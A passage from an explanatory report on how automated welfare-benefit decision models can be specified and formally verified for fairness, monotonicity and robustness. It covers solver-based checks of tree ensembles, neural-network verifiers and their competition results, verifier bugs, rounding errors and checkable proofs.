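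But neither property ensures that the model treats men and women equally, because other inputs can act as proxies for sex by carrying much of the same information. Suppose a model has no data on sex and flags everyone whose income changed in each of the last three months. If 300 of 1,000 women and 100 of 1,000 men have such incomes, the model flags women three times as often. An examiner who changed a woman's recorded sex to "male" would get the same result, because her income history would be the same.

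*France's Digital Inquisition*, by Lighthouse Reports, describes an audit that found evidence that CNAF's score discriminated directly and indirectly against groups protected under French law. Journalists and their partners reached this conclusion, not a court. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion disadvantages one group, and its lawfulness usually depends on whether the agency can justify the criterion. A formula can express the disparity, but the agency would have to justify the criterion in some other way. If the agency deletes the protected attribute from all records, it can no longer measure how each group fares.

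Monotonicity is the property that a change in one direction never moves the outcome in the other. For benefits it can express the principle that more need never lowers entitlement. If $f$ is the amount paid, $i$ and $i'$ are two incomes, and everything else stays the same, then

$$i' \le i \;\Rightarrow\; f(i', z) \ge f(i, z)$$

A learned model can easily break this rule. If very low incomes in the training data often came from incomplete forms that officials had refused, the model may give a household with an income of 100 euros a worse score than one with 300. The rule also doesn't hold for every benefit. The US earned income tax credit rises with earnings at the bottom of the scale because Congress wanted to reward work. The translator therefore has to determine from the statute, not from a general idea of fairness, whether a benefit should rise or fall with income.

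Robustness concerns small errors in the data. Alberti and colleagues give the standard definition for an input $x$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest error to be tolerated:

$$\text{for all } x':\quad \lVert x - x' \rVert \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(x')$$

The double bars denote the distance between two inputs. A single distance makes little sense for benefit records, because an error of one child matters more than an error of one euro. A separate tolerance for each field is better, for example 10 euros for income and none for the number of children.

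The agency also cannot demand this property for every applicant. With an income limit, a single cent changes the outcome for someone exactly at the limit. More generally, if no small change in the inputs ever changed a decision, everyone would get the same decision, at least where the inputs vary continuously, because a series of small changes can connect any applicant to any other. A usable version therefore leaves out a narrow band around the legal limits. It might require that, for a household at least 10 euros below the income limit, no income error of up to 10 euros turns payment into refusal.

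Group fairness compares rates. For groups A and B and a permitted gap $\delta$, such as two percentage points, one version is

$$\lvert P(\text{flagged} \mid A) - P(\text{flagged} \mid B) \rvert \le \delta$$

Here $P(\text{flagged} \mid A)$ is the share of group A that the model flags. Unlike the other properties, this one depends on who applies as well as on the model. The same model may satisfy it in one city and violate it in another where irregular work is more common among women. Whoever writes the specification therefore has to name a population and a period.

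### When two fairness measures conflict

Vidal and Ferry (2026) warn in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that notions of fairness are sometimes incompatible. For example, an agency might check two groups of 1,000 claimants each, with 100 incorrect claims in group A and 300 in group B. Because it wants equal error rates, it chooses a model that flags 80 percent of the incorrect claims and 10 percent of the correct ones in both groups. About 47 percent of the flagged claims in group A are then actually incorrect, compared with 77 percent in group B, so the model would fail a rule that requires flags to be equally reliable for both groups.

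| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims flagged | 80 of 100 | 240 of 300 |
| Correct claims flagged | 90 of 900 | 70 of 700 |
| Share of flagged claims that are incorrect | 80 of 170 (47 percent) | 240 of 310 (77 percent) |

A claimant with a correct claim is equally likely to be wrongly flagged in either group. But more than half of the flagged people in group A did nothing wrong, compared with less than a quarter in group B. Someone in group A could reasonably call this difference unfair.

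Suppose the agency now wants a flag to be equally likely to be correct in both groups. If the model still catches 80 incorrect claims in group A, it can wrongly flag only about 23 people there instead of 90. The risk of a false accusation then falls to 2.6 percent in group A and stays at 10 percent in group B, almost four times as high.

Better training would not remove the conflict unless it removed the false accusations too. Let $p$ be the share of incorrect claims in a group, $t$ the share of incorrect claims that the model flags and $q$ the share of correct claims that it flags. The share of flagged claims that are incorrect is

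$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)q}$$

If $t$ and $q$ are the same in both groups but $p$ differs, the results also differ, unless the model flags no correct claims or catches no incorrect ones. The agency has to make a legal and political choice about which measure to put into the specification. It should also doubt its figures for $p$, because if investigators used to visit group B more often, they will have found more errors there, whatever the true rate.

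### Terms that call for judgement

All these properties use inputs that someone can record as a number or a category. A term such as "reasonable excuse" is hard to record this way. An agency could list illness, bereavement and cancelled trains, but then a jobseeker misses an appointment because the police are interviewing her as a witness. The agency can add that to the list, but the next case will involve another excuse that isn't on it. In their introductory book, Catala's developers ask readers to be cautious about automating anything beyond taxes and social benefits.

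A longer list would not remove the legal objection. When a statute gives officials discretion, they generally may not bind themselves in advance to a rigid rule. Lawyers call doing so fettering the discretion. OPC's note lists "reasonable efforts", a "fit and proper person" and "the public interest" as typical matters of judgement. It warns departments that parliamentary committees will look for systems that inflexibly apply predetermined criteria to decisions that should depend on the individual case. A learned model would not remove the objection either, because one trained on past findings about excuses would apply the habits of earlier officials to everyone.

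The previous version, OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2025), suggested a compromise in which agencies might write procedures setting out when an official "would always be satisfied, or not satisfied" about a matter. The 2026 version drops this suggestion but keeps the advice to consult the Attorney-General's Department. Procedures for automatic acceptance and automatic rejection carry different risks. If a program accepts every excuse backed by a hospital record, few claimants will have reason to complain, and officials have more time for other cases. But rejecting every excuse of a certain kind shuts out people with unusual reasons, whom the discretion exists to protect.

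A better answer to the objection is to leave the judgement to a person and verify that the case reaches one. In the benefit example, the property would be

$$\text{refused over savings at time } t \;\Rightarrow\; \text{an official decided on hardship at some time } t' < t$$

This formula concerns only the order of events, which a programmer can specify exactly, and does not define hardship. Checking a similar property would have revealed the step missing from the Australian jobseeker system after "must" became "may".

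If the program refers households to an official only when they tick a box marked "hardship", it will refuse people who do not know that the exception exists. Whether a case needs judgement can itself be a matter of judgement, so the safer trigger for referral is a plain fact, in this case savings above the limit. Officials will then have more cases to read, and an agency that automated to save staff may resist this.

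A recorded decision also doesn't prove that anybody thought about the case. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, argues that mandatory digital tools shape how officials work through a decision and what enters the record that courts later read. If a screen offers only six permitted excuses, the official is again limited to a fixed list. An agency can require that the form never preselects an answer, always accepts a reason outside the list and lets the official decide either way, and these requirements can be checked. But a reviewer or a court has to judge from the reasons in the file whether the official gave the household's circumstances real consideration.

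## How is a rule proved to hold for every possible applicant?

Once a property is written as a formula, a program can search for a case that breaks it. The search has to cover every possible applicant, which is very hard for most learned models. Tree ensembles, which add up or average the outputs of many small decision trees, are an exception up to a certain size. Each tree contains a few yes-or-no questions about an applicant, such as whether their income is below 500 euros a month, and ends in a number. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, cite studies in which such models outperform neural networks on data in rows and columns, the format in which agencies usually hold records about people.

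### From people to boxes

Incomes of 120 and 480 euros give the same answer to the question "below 500?". If no question in any tree separates two applicants, every tree gives them the same number. The questions therefore divide the space of applicants into boxes, and everyone in a box gets the same score. One box might contain everyone with an income from 300 to 600 euros, an age under 50 and no second nationality.

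Comparing boxes is then enough to check individual fairness. The property fails if an applicant could move between two boxes with opposite decisions by changing only the protected attribute. If no such pair exists, the property holds for every applicant in the range, including people whose circumstances never appeared in the training data.

The number of boxes is finite but can be enormous. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a loan model has three trees with three, four and two possible endings, which makes 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 combinations. Some of these boxes are empty because they require an income that is both under 300 and at least 600. The models in their experiments had 50 trees with up to eight endings each, which allows up to $8^{50}$ combinations, or about $10^{45}$. Even if most of them are empty, no computer could list them all.

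### Asking a solver for a counterexample

Researchers use an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver for this search. The solver takes a set of conditions on numbers and true-or-false statements, and either finds values that meet all of them or shows that none exist. Kumar (2026) gives a small example in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*. For the conditions $x_1 + x_2 > 10$ and $x_1 < 0$, a solver might return $x_1 = -1$ and $x_2 = 12$. With the added condition $x_2 < 5$, it would report that there is no solution. *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances* (2020) is an early account of how to use such solvers on tree ensembles.

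For individual fairness, the examiner writes down a description of a violation in four steps:

1. Introduce two applicants, with incomes $i$ and $i'$ and nationality entries $n$ and $n'$, and state the range that each input may take.
2. Write every tree as an "if, then, otherwise" expression, once for each applicant, and add up the trees to get the scores $s(i, n)$ and $s(i', n')$.
3. Require the applicants to be equal in everything except the protected attribute.
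4. Require opposite decisions.

If a positive score grants the benefit, the last two steps read:

$$i = i', \quad n \neq n', \quad s(i, n) > 0, \quad s(i', n') \le 0$$

Any values that the solver finds are a counterexample. If it shows that none exist, it has proved the property for the whole range. A single condition can eliminate many boxes at once, so the solver does not need to check them one by one. Once it has assumed an income above 500, for instance, it can ignore every branch for lower incomes.

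Kumar notes that the solver always reaches an answer on formulas of this kind, which only compare inputs with fixed thresholds and add constants. The method is therefore complete as well as sound, although the solver may take a very long time.

### A second nationality

Suppose an agency uses a model with two decision trees to decide who gets a benefit. Applicants have incomes from 0 to 1,000 euros. Tree 1 gives +0.6 for an income under 500 euros and −0.4 otherwise. Tree 2 gives −0.5 for a second nationality and +0.1 otherwise. The agency grants the benefit if the sum is positive. It later retrains the model, and the +0.1 in tree 2 becomes +0.5.

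| Income | Second nationality | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | No | 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, grant | 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, grant |
| Under 500 | Yes | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, grant | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, grant |
| 500 and above | No | −0.4 + 0.1 = −0.3, refuse | −0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1, grant |
| 500 and above | Yes | −0.4 − 0.5 = −0.9, refuse | −0.4 − 0.5 = −0.9, refuse |

In the original model, a second nationality lowers every applicant's score by 0.6 but never changes a decision. An examiner who read only the list of inputs would have seen nationality but could not have known its effect.

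A solver can reach the same result without a table. Let $t$ be the output of tree 1. For nationality to matter, an applicant without a second nationality must succeed, so $t + 0.1 > 0$, and an otherwise identical applicant with one must fail, so $t - 0.5 \le 0$. Together these conditions give

$$-0.1 < t \le 0.5$$

Tree 1 can only produce 0.6 or −0.4, and neither lies in this window. The opposite case, in which a second nationality helps, would need $t$ to be both above 0.5 and at most −0.1, which is impossible. Neither case has a solution, which completes the proof.

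In the retrained model the window widens to $-0.5 < t \le 0.5$, which includes −0.4. The solver might now return two applicants who both earn 700 euros. The one without a second nationality scores 0.1 and gets the benefit, while the other scores −0.9 and does not. The same happens at every income from 500 to 1,000, which is half the range.

The proof for the original model covers its decisions but not its scores. If the agency raised the pass mark from 0 to 0.5, applicants with an income under 500 would pass with a score of 0.7 or fail with 0.1, depending on their nationality. Nationality would also matter if officials used the scores to rank people for investigation. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter property that compares the scores themselves. A model violates this property whenever a change in the protected attribute moves the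 score by more than a chosen gap. With a gap of 0.5, all four boxes of the original model would violate it.

### Larger models

In a model with many trees, the protected attribute again affects the decision only when the other trees' scores add up to a number within a certain range, and the solver has to determine whether they can. Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, proved that this problem is NP-hard, like the verification of neural networks, even when each tree contains a single question. They started from the classic puzzle of whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to exactly a given target. They turned each number into a tree that contributes either that number or zero, then added a tree for the protected attribute that makes the range so narrow that only the target falls within it. With 50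 numbers there are more than $10^{15}$ possible selections.

Real models are often easier to verify than this worst case. Varshney and colleagues report that their tool can handle ensembles of up to 800 trees, each up to eight questions deep. Kumar timed a solver on models that predict lateral spreading, the sideways movement of ground in an earthquake. With 100 trees, checking a property of a single input usually took less than five seconds. Proving that stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk, which requires comparing two inputs, took 480 seconds.

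Kumar also found a much faster proof of that last property. If no single tree's output falls as shaking increases, their sum cannot fall either, so the solver can check each tree separately. All 100 checks together took 0.6 seconds. But if a tree fails its check, the whole model may still have the property, because other trees may compensate. The same shortcut would not work for the original benefit model, where tree 2 depends on nationality even though the decision does not.

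### Matching the model in use

A proof applies to the formula the examiner wrote, which may differ from the model the agency runs. Boosted trees usually add a constant to every score, and Kumar warns that the software he used stores this constant separately from the trees. If the original benefit model had a constant of 0.4 and the examiner overlooked it, the solver would still report that nationality never changes a decision, but applicants with an income of 500 or more would actually score 0.1 without a second nationality and −0.5 with one.

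Rounding can cause smaller errors of the same kind. XGBoost, a common program for training boosted trees, uses 32-bit numbers, while an SMT solver calculates exactly. Kumar therefore rounded the thresholds in the formula to 32-bit precision and then ran every counterexample through the real model, a simple safeguard that any agency could copy.

A proof holds only for the stated range of inputs. Kumar's range covered 7,289 of the 7,291 sites in the data, so the proofs do not apply to the other two. If an agency's proof covers incomes only up to 1,000 euros, its software should refer applicants with higher incomes to an official.

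### How much of the range is unfair?

One counterexample does not show whether a fault affects a single odd income or half of all possible cases. *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (2022) therefore criticises an earlier solver-based method for treating fairness as a "binary, unconditional property". Zhao and colleagues measure the share of the input space in which changing the protected attribute does not change the decision. For the retrained benefit model, this share is one half.

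They use a definition that Athavale and colleagues introduced for neural networks in 2024, which has two adjustable settings. The tolerance $\epsilon$ allows the two applicants to differ slightly in other respects, for instance by five euros of income. The confidence threshold $\kappa$ leaves out applicants about whom the model is unsure. If $c(x)$ is the model's confidence in its decision on $x$, the property for two applicants $x$ and $x'$ with different protected attributes is

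$$\lvert x_i - x'_i \rvert \le \epsilon_i \text{ for every other input } i, \text{ and } c(x) > \kappa \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(x')$$

The second setting, the confidence threshold, serves the same purpose as the band around the legal limits in the robustness property, since almost every model would fail without it. Zhao and colleagues defend the threshold by arguing that organisations often exclude low-confidence outputs from decision-making. A benefits agency can rely on this argument only if it sends low-confidence cases to an official. If the software decides them anyway, the measure leaves out the people closest to the line, for whom a small bias matters most.

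To calculate the share, the program uses the solver to find a pair of boxes that contains a violation. It determines which applicants in the first box are affected, adds the size of that region to a running total and excludes the pair from further searches. Stopping the program early still gives a guaranteed range. For example, if it has found 60 percent of the space to be fair and 10 percent unfair, with 30 percent unexamined, the fair share lies between 60 and 90 percent.

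Zhao and colleagues tested this on five public datasets, about incomes, bank marketing, reoffending, credit and law students. Each model had 50 trees, at most three questions deep. Their program found the exact share in all 25 settings, in 131 seconds on average. They compared it with three versions of a method from neural-network research, which keeps splitting the input space and uses the solver to check whether each part is free of counterexamples. Within the ten-minute limit, these versions finished 5, 9 and 6 of the 25 settings, and none finished any of the 15 that allowed a tolerance. Without a tolerance, the older method was sometimes faster. For race in the reoffending data, its best version took 11 seconds and the new program took 34.

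Age could change the decision in about 8 percent of the bank-marketing model's input space, and gender in about 2 percent of the credit model's. In three of the ten combinations of dataset and attribute, the model was completely fair. The program took less than a tenth of a second for each of these three, which suggests the trees did not use the attribute at all.

Testing can easily miss small unfair regions. In the credit model, age mattered in only 0.04 percent of the space. Four testing tools searched for unfair cases for an hour each, and the most successful found 1,930. Zhao and colleagues' program mapped the whole region and drew almost a million distinct cases from it in 32 seconds. In one model of the law-student data, about 0.1 percent of the space was unfair, and two of the four testing tools found no unfair cases.

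The computation needed for an exact answer rises steeply with the number of boxes, and 50 shallow trees make a fairly small model. Naik and colleagues therefore estimate the number of unfair boxes. In their experiments, they aim for an estimate within 10 percent of the true number, with 90 percent confidence. They suggest that a regulator might require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1 percent of the input space. With these settings, an estimate of 0.9 percent or less would pass, one above 1.1 percent would fail, and anything in between would need a more precise run. Even with estimation, their program finished only 1,552 of 3,194 test problems within half an hour each, compared with 721 for the next best tool. It completed fewer than half of the problems in which the trees used more than 400 different thresholds.

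A regulator who adopted such a limit would also have to specify what the 1 percent is a percentage of. Naik and colleagues count boxes, and boxes differ in size. Suppose the retrained benefit model had a third tree that changed the score slightly at an income of 990 euros. Four of the six resulting boxes would be unfair, so the share of unfair boxes would rise from one half to two thirds, although the same applicants would be affected.

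### Violations that describe nobody

The solver's formula allows a 19-year-old with 30 years of pension contributions. An agency could reasonably object that a counterexample like this harms nobody. Varshney and colleagues agree that such cases are weak evidence. They show two images of meaningless blobs that a model for reading handwritten digits classifies as a 3 and an 8.

An examiner can add conditions that exclude impossible records, such as the condition that nobody has contributed for more years than have passed since they turned 15. Each condition needs a good reason, because a wrong condition removes real people from the proof. The condition "nobody under 18 has children", for example, would exclude some teenage parents.

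Varshney and colleagues instead steer the search towards realistic cases in two ways. The first multiplies the frequencies of a record's values in the data and favours records with a high product. This treats the inputs as independent, so it might still produce the 19-year-old with 30 years of contributions, since both values are common. The second avoids combinations of values that appear in few records, which should exclude this case.

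This kind of search produces more convincing counterexamples, but it is a poor basis for a proof, because a proof must also cover rare applicants. Models also tend to go wrong where data are scarce. Kumar describes an earlier earthquake model that was about 84 percent accurate even though it sometimes predicted less danger from stronger shaking. The errors were in regions with few observations, so they hardly affected the accuracy. In a benefits system, data are scarce for people in unusual circumstances, such as a refugee without a tax history or a widower with five children.

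A verifier can also keep the whole range but weight each part by how many people are in it. Vidal and Ferry describe a tool called FairSquare that does this for group fairness, which depends on who applies. It fills the region of interest with boxes, as Zhao and colleagues do, but adds up their probabilities under a model of the population instead of their sizes. The retrained benefit model is unfair in half of the income range, from 500 euros up, but the fault could affect 4 percent of applicants or 80 percent, depending on how many earn that much. The accuracy of these figures depends on the population model.

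An agency can use weights to decide which fault to repair first, but not to excuse a fault. If the law forbids decisions based on nationality, refusing even one real applicant on that ground is unlawful. The agency should therefore first try to prove that the rule holds for every legally and logically possible record.

### Building the property in

When a proof fails, the agency has to change the model, and one way is to repair it directly. Vidal and Ferry mention FairRepair, which reverses the decisions at the ends of selected branches or adds new questions to those branches, while limiting how much the model's behaviour changes.

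An agency can also impose the property during training, but this may not achieve everything it needs. Kumar's ordinary model was 82.5 percent accurate and broke all four safety rules he had specified. He retrained it so that the predicted risk could only rise with stronger shaking and only fall with deeper groundwater and greater distance from a riverbank or similar edge. Accuracy dropped to 69.3 percent, and the model still broke three of the rules. Under one of these, no site with groundwater deeper than five metres could count as dangerous. The constraint made the predicted risk fall with depth but did not guarantee that it would be low enough at five metres. Similarly, an agency can train a model so that a higher income never helps an applicant, but the model may still refuse someone whose income is below the legal limit.

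*Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) proposes a method of training neural networks that is meant to guarantee individual fairness from start to finish. The method begins with a network whose weights are tiny random numbers. This network is not very accurate, but a verifier can prove it fair, which took between 2 and 38 minutes on the paper's six datasets. During training, the program randomly replaces the protected attribute in some of the records, with a probability chosen so that the attribute's influence on the weights cancels out on average.

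In the finished networks, changing the protected attribute did not alter the decision on any test record. With ordinary training, it altered about 3 percent of decisions in the income data and 74 percent in the law-school data. Average accuracy fell slightly, from 80.8 to 80.2 percent. The exception was the reoffending data, where accuracy fell from 72.5 to 67.8 percent.

Zhang and Sun's mathematics does not fully support their claim that the fairness of these networks is formally proven. Their main theorem states that a network is "expected" to remain fair after an update, and the argument depends on the updates being small. An influence that cancels out on average may not cancel out exactly at every step, and the test records cover only a tiny part of the input space.

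Their comparison also leaves out the simplest alternative, which is to delete the protected attribute. Deletion achieves individual fairness without special training. It is harder when one field combines protected and permitted information, as in a German credit dataset that records sex and marital status together, but even then the agency could often split the field. Neither method prevents other inputs from acting as proxies for the protected attribute.

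An agency that used this training method and wanted a proof would still have to run a verifier on the finished network. Zhang and Sun report that other researchers ran a verifier on 25 networks trained in the usual way. It proved none of them fair, finding counterexamples for 19 and reaching no answer on the other 6.

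## How far does proof reach for neural networks, and can the verifier be trusted?

A tree ensemble gives everyone in the same box the same score, so a verifier can compare boxes. A neural network's score can change a little with every euro of income, so verifiers for neural networks instead calculate a range that must contain the score. If that range is too wide to settle the question, they split the problem into cases.

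A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results and applies a function to the sum. Verification researchers most often study the ReLU function, which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. A reader can learn little from the weights alone. Bollig compares two networks with three ReLU units each. One returns the larger of its two inputs. The other has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, and what it computes is much less clear.

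### Bounds first, then cases

Suppose a network calculates a payment $y$ from two inputs, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

The property to prove is that $y$ is never negative. The simplest method carries intervals through the network, one layer at a time:

1. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ lies between 0 and 2, and the difference $x_1 - x_2$ between −1 and 1.
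2. After ReLU, the first unit lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1.
3. So $y$ is at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2.

These bounds are correct, but they do not prove the property, because the lower bound of −1 is below zero. They are also too loose. For $y$ to reach −1, the sum would have to be 0 and the difference 1, which would require $x_1$ to be both 0 and 1. The interval method allows this impossible case because it treats the two units as independent.

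Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe a more precise method called CROWN. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines and expresses the bounds in terms of the original inputs. If a unit's sum $z$ ranges from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$, the upper line is

$$\text{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

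For the second unit, $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, so its output is at most $(x_1 - x_2 + 1)/2$. The first unit's sum is never negative, so ReLU leaves it unchanged. This gives

$$y \;\ge\; x_1 + x_2 - \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} \;=\; 0.5\,x_1 + 1.5\,x_2 - 0.5 \;\ge\; -0.5$$

The bound has improved from −1 to −0.5, which is still not enough.

The verifier now splits the problem on the sign of $x_1 - x_2$. If the difference is negative, the second unit outputs zero and $y = x_1 + x_2$. Otherwise the unit outputs the difference, and $y = (x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_2$. Neither expression can be negative, and the two cases cover every input, so the property holds.

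This combination is known as branch-and-bound. On a larger network, the verifier splits any undecided case again on another unit, until it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time. The cases form a tree. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* that the bound nearly always improves with each split along a branch. Their program therefore makes several splits at once and works back if it has made more than it needed. On 500 image-recognition problems, this cut the average time by 17 to 30 percent.

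### Why some proofs never finish

Katz and colleagues showed that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and branch-and-bound illustrates the difficulty. Each unit that needs a split can double the number of cases, so ten such units can produce up to 1,024 cases, and 40 can produce about a trillion. In the worst case, an agency that doubled its computing power could handle only one more such unit in the same time.

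Many problems are far easier than this, because only undecided units need a split. In the example, one of the two units did not need one. A program called Relusplitter creates harder test problems by rewriting a network so that more of its units can switch between zero and a positive output, while the network still computes the same function. Two models that decide every case identically can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to verify.

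The result also means that even a complete verifier may leave some problems unsettled in practice, because every real run has a time limit. A public body buying such a tool should ask what share of problems like its own the tool settles within that limit.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The main track of the 2026 verifier competition had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines CROWN with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. According to Ladner and colleagues, it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Almost a third of the problems came from one set about tiny networks that classify sentences. Without that set, the verifier settled 91 percent.

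| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 seconds | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
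| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The winner settled every problem about the largest network, even though it had about 1,900 times as many parameters as the transformers. Some of those problems involved changing only a single pixel, and transformers contain more complicated operations than ReLU. The share of problems settled also depends on how researchers chose them, and those who supplied the transformer and CIFAR-100 sets had removed the easy ones. Across the whole track, even SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that never splits a problem, settled 46 percent.

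Progress is clearest on the collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues first verified in 2017. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems, many in a few seconds each.

Memory also limits verification, because standard verifiers must fit a network's weights and the equations for its bounds on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of splitting this load between two processors. The first method divided the calculations and cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes on a very wide network. But inside each part their program fell back on simple intervals, and on a six-layer network the bounds shifted by up to 792, which left them correct but far too loose to be useful. The second method divided only the stored weights and reassembled them one layer at a time. It gave the same bounds as a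 single processor and cut peak memory by 34 to 39 percent on wide networks. It helped less once branch-and-bound began, because most of the memory then went to adjustable settings for each unit.

A network that scores benefit claims might have a few dozen inputs and thousands of parameters, so its size alone should rarely prevent a proof. The competition offers only indirect evidence for this, since none of the problem sets that Ladner and colleagues describe involves decisions about people. The most relevant results come from a smaller second track, which covers properties that compare two runs. The winner settled all 50 problems about monotonicity in the collision-avoidance networks, finding a counterexample each time. It also settled all 50 problems in a set about pairs of networks with the same structure, 46 of them with a proof. An agency could use proofs about such pairs to show that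 a retrained model still treats a defined group of claimants as the old one did.

### Why most proofs stay close to one input

Most competition problems concern local robustness around one input, partly because narrow ranges produce tight bounds. Suppose that in the payment example $x_1$ lies between 0.7 and 0.8 and $x_2$ between 0.2 and 0.3. The sum then lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the difference between 0.4 and 0.6, and $y$ between 0.3 and 0.7. Simple intervals are now enough to prove that $y$ is positive without splitting, although they failed over the full range.

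Even these narrow proofs are hard to obtain for images. One of the competition's classifiers, which its developers had trained to be robust, was right on 83.5 percent of test pictures. A verifier could prove for only 66 percent of the test pictures that the classifier's correct answer would stay the same under changes of up to 2 steps in any colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255.

A local proof might show a claimant that an error of 10 euros in her recorded income could not have changed the decision. An agency could try to produce one for every applicant. At two seconds each, 100,000 applicants would take about 56 hours on one machine. These proofs would not cover next month's applicants.

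Proofs that cover a whole range of states exist for small networks. In one set of 12 control-system problems, the property had to hold in every state within the system's limits, and the winner settled all of them. Those networks had only two to six inputs.

### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is a program, and Elboher, Isac and colleagues note in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) that sound algorithms sometimes have faulty implementations. The 2026 competition produced several examples. In one, NeuralSAT correctly settled 89 percent of the sentence problems, but 86 penalties reduced its score on that set to zero.

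The organisers penalise tools for false proofs and also for reporting a counterexample that is missing or invalid. Agate, an early prototype, received 955 penalties, partly because a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. An invalid counterexample is fairly harmless, since anyone who runs the network on it will notice the error. A false proof is more dangerous because nothing about the answer looks wrong.

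On hard problems, the organisers often do not know the right answer, so they discover a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the transformer problems, the tool ACT reported 200 proofs out of 200, while the overall winner reported 123. Nobody can tell from these problems whether ACT was right, because the problem set's creators had removed most of those with a counterexample and no tool found one in the rest. A program that always printed "proved" would have received the same score.

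Researchers have built two sets of problems to expose such errors. SAT ReLU turns 100 logic puzzles, half of them solvable, into networks, so the answers are known in advance. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that standard search methods rarely find, so it can catch a tool that misses them and wrongly reports a proof. The α,β-CROWN team created SoundnessBench, and their own tool received its only penalty there.

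Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second. It settled 3,108 problems in the main track without a penalty. Even so, a court could hardly rely on a competition result alone, whether people or AI wrote the code.

Running a second verifier is an easy safeguard if the two tools are independent. But SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN, for example, use the same software library to calculate bounds, so a bug in that library could make both give wrong results.

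### Rounding errors

Like the solvers for tree ensembles, many neural-network verifiers ignore the rounding in the real program. Suppose a score is the sum of 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000, and any positive score grants the benefit. The exact sum is 1, so the claimant should be paid. But the 32-bit format common in neural networks has too few digits for 100,000,001. A program that adds the numbers from left to right rounds the first result to 100,000,000, gets a final score of 0 and refuses the claim. If it adds the two large numbers first, it gets 1 and pays. Numbers this large are unusual, but much smaller errors can also change the decision for someone very close to the pass mark.

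Rounding also made it hard to judge the competition. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples that missed the specified limits slightly, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet the specification exactly. If its output misses by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers do not use the result against another tool's proof.

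An agency can guard against rounding errors by proving slightly more than it needs, for example that every eligible household scores at least 0.001 instead of 0. This works only if someone has shown that rounding never shifts a score by more than 0.001. The agency can also use a verifier that accounts for rounding itself. PyRAT's developers say their tool does this on ordinary processors.

### Proofs that another program can check

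Users don't have to trust a verifier if it also outputs a proof that a smaller, independent program can check. For the payment example, the proof would be a tree with two branches, one for $x_1 < x_2$ and one for $x_1 \ge x_2$. The checker would confirm that the branches cover all inputs, that $y$ equals $x_1 + x_2$ in the first and $2x_2$ in the second, and that neither expression can be negative. The check would not depend on why the verifier chose that split. An error in the verifier could still waste time, but the checker would reject a false proof unless the checker itself was faulty.

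Marabou, an established verifier, can already produce such trees. However, Elboher and colleagues note that a tree can become enormous as the number of splits grows, and that the verifier has to switch off some shortcuts that the proof format does not support. They propose first merging similar units to make a smaller network. The complete proof then shows both that the property holds for the smaller network and that this result carries over to the original. They had not yet implemented or tested the combined method, so the benefits they expect are unconfirmed.

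The competition's organisers have a long-term goal of making proofs compulsory. The case for requiring them is even stronger for public decisions, because a claimant's expert could use a checkable proof to test the agency's claim without buying the same verifier or trusting the company that sold it. The expert would still need access to the model.

### What exactly did the verifier prove?

Most of these tools accept queries in VNN-LIB, the competition's standard language. A query describes a violation, as in the solver method for tree ensembles. For the payment example, the query requires both inputs to lie between 0 and 1 and $y$ to be below 0. The answer "unsatisfiable" means that no input in that range produces a negative payment.

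The first version of the VNN-LIB language had no formal grammar or defined meaning, and developers built tools that read it in incompatible ways. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) supply both in *VNN-LIB 2.0* and use Agda, a program for computer-checked mathematics, to check the consistency of their definitions.

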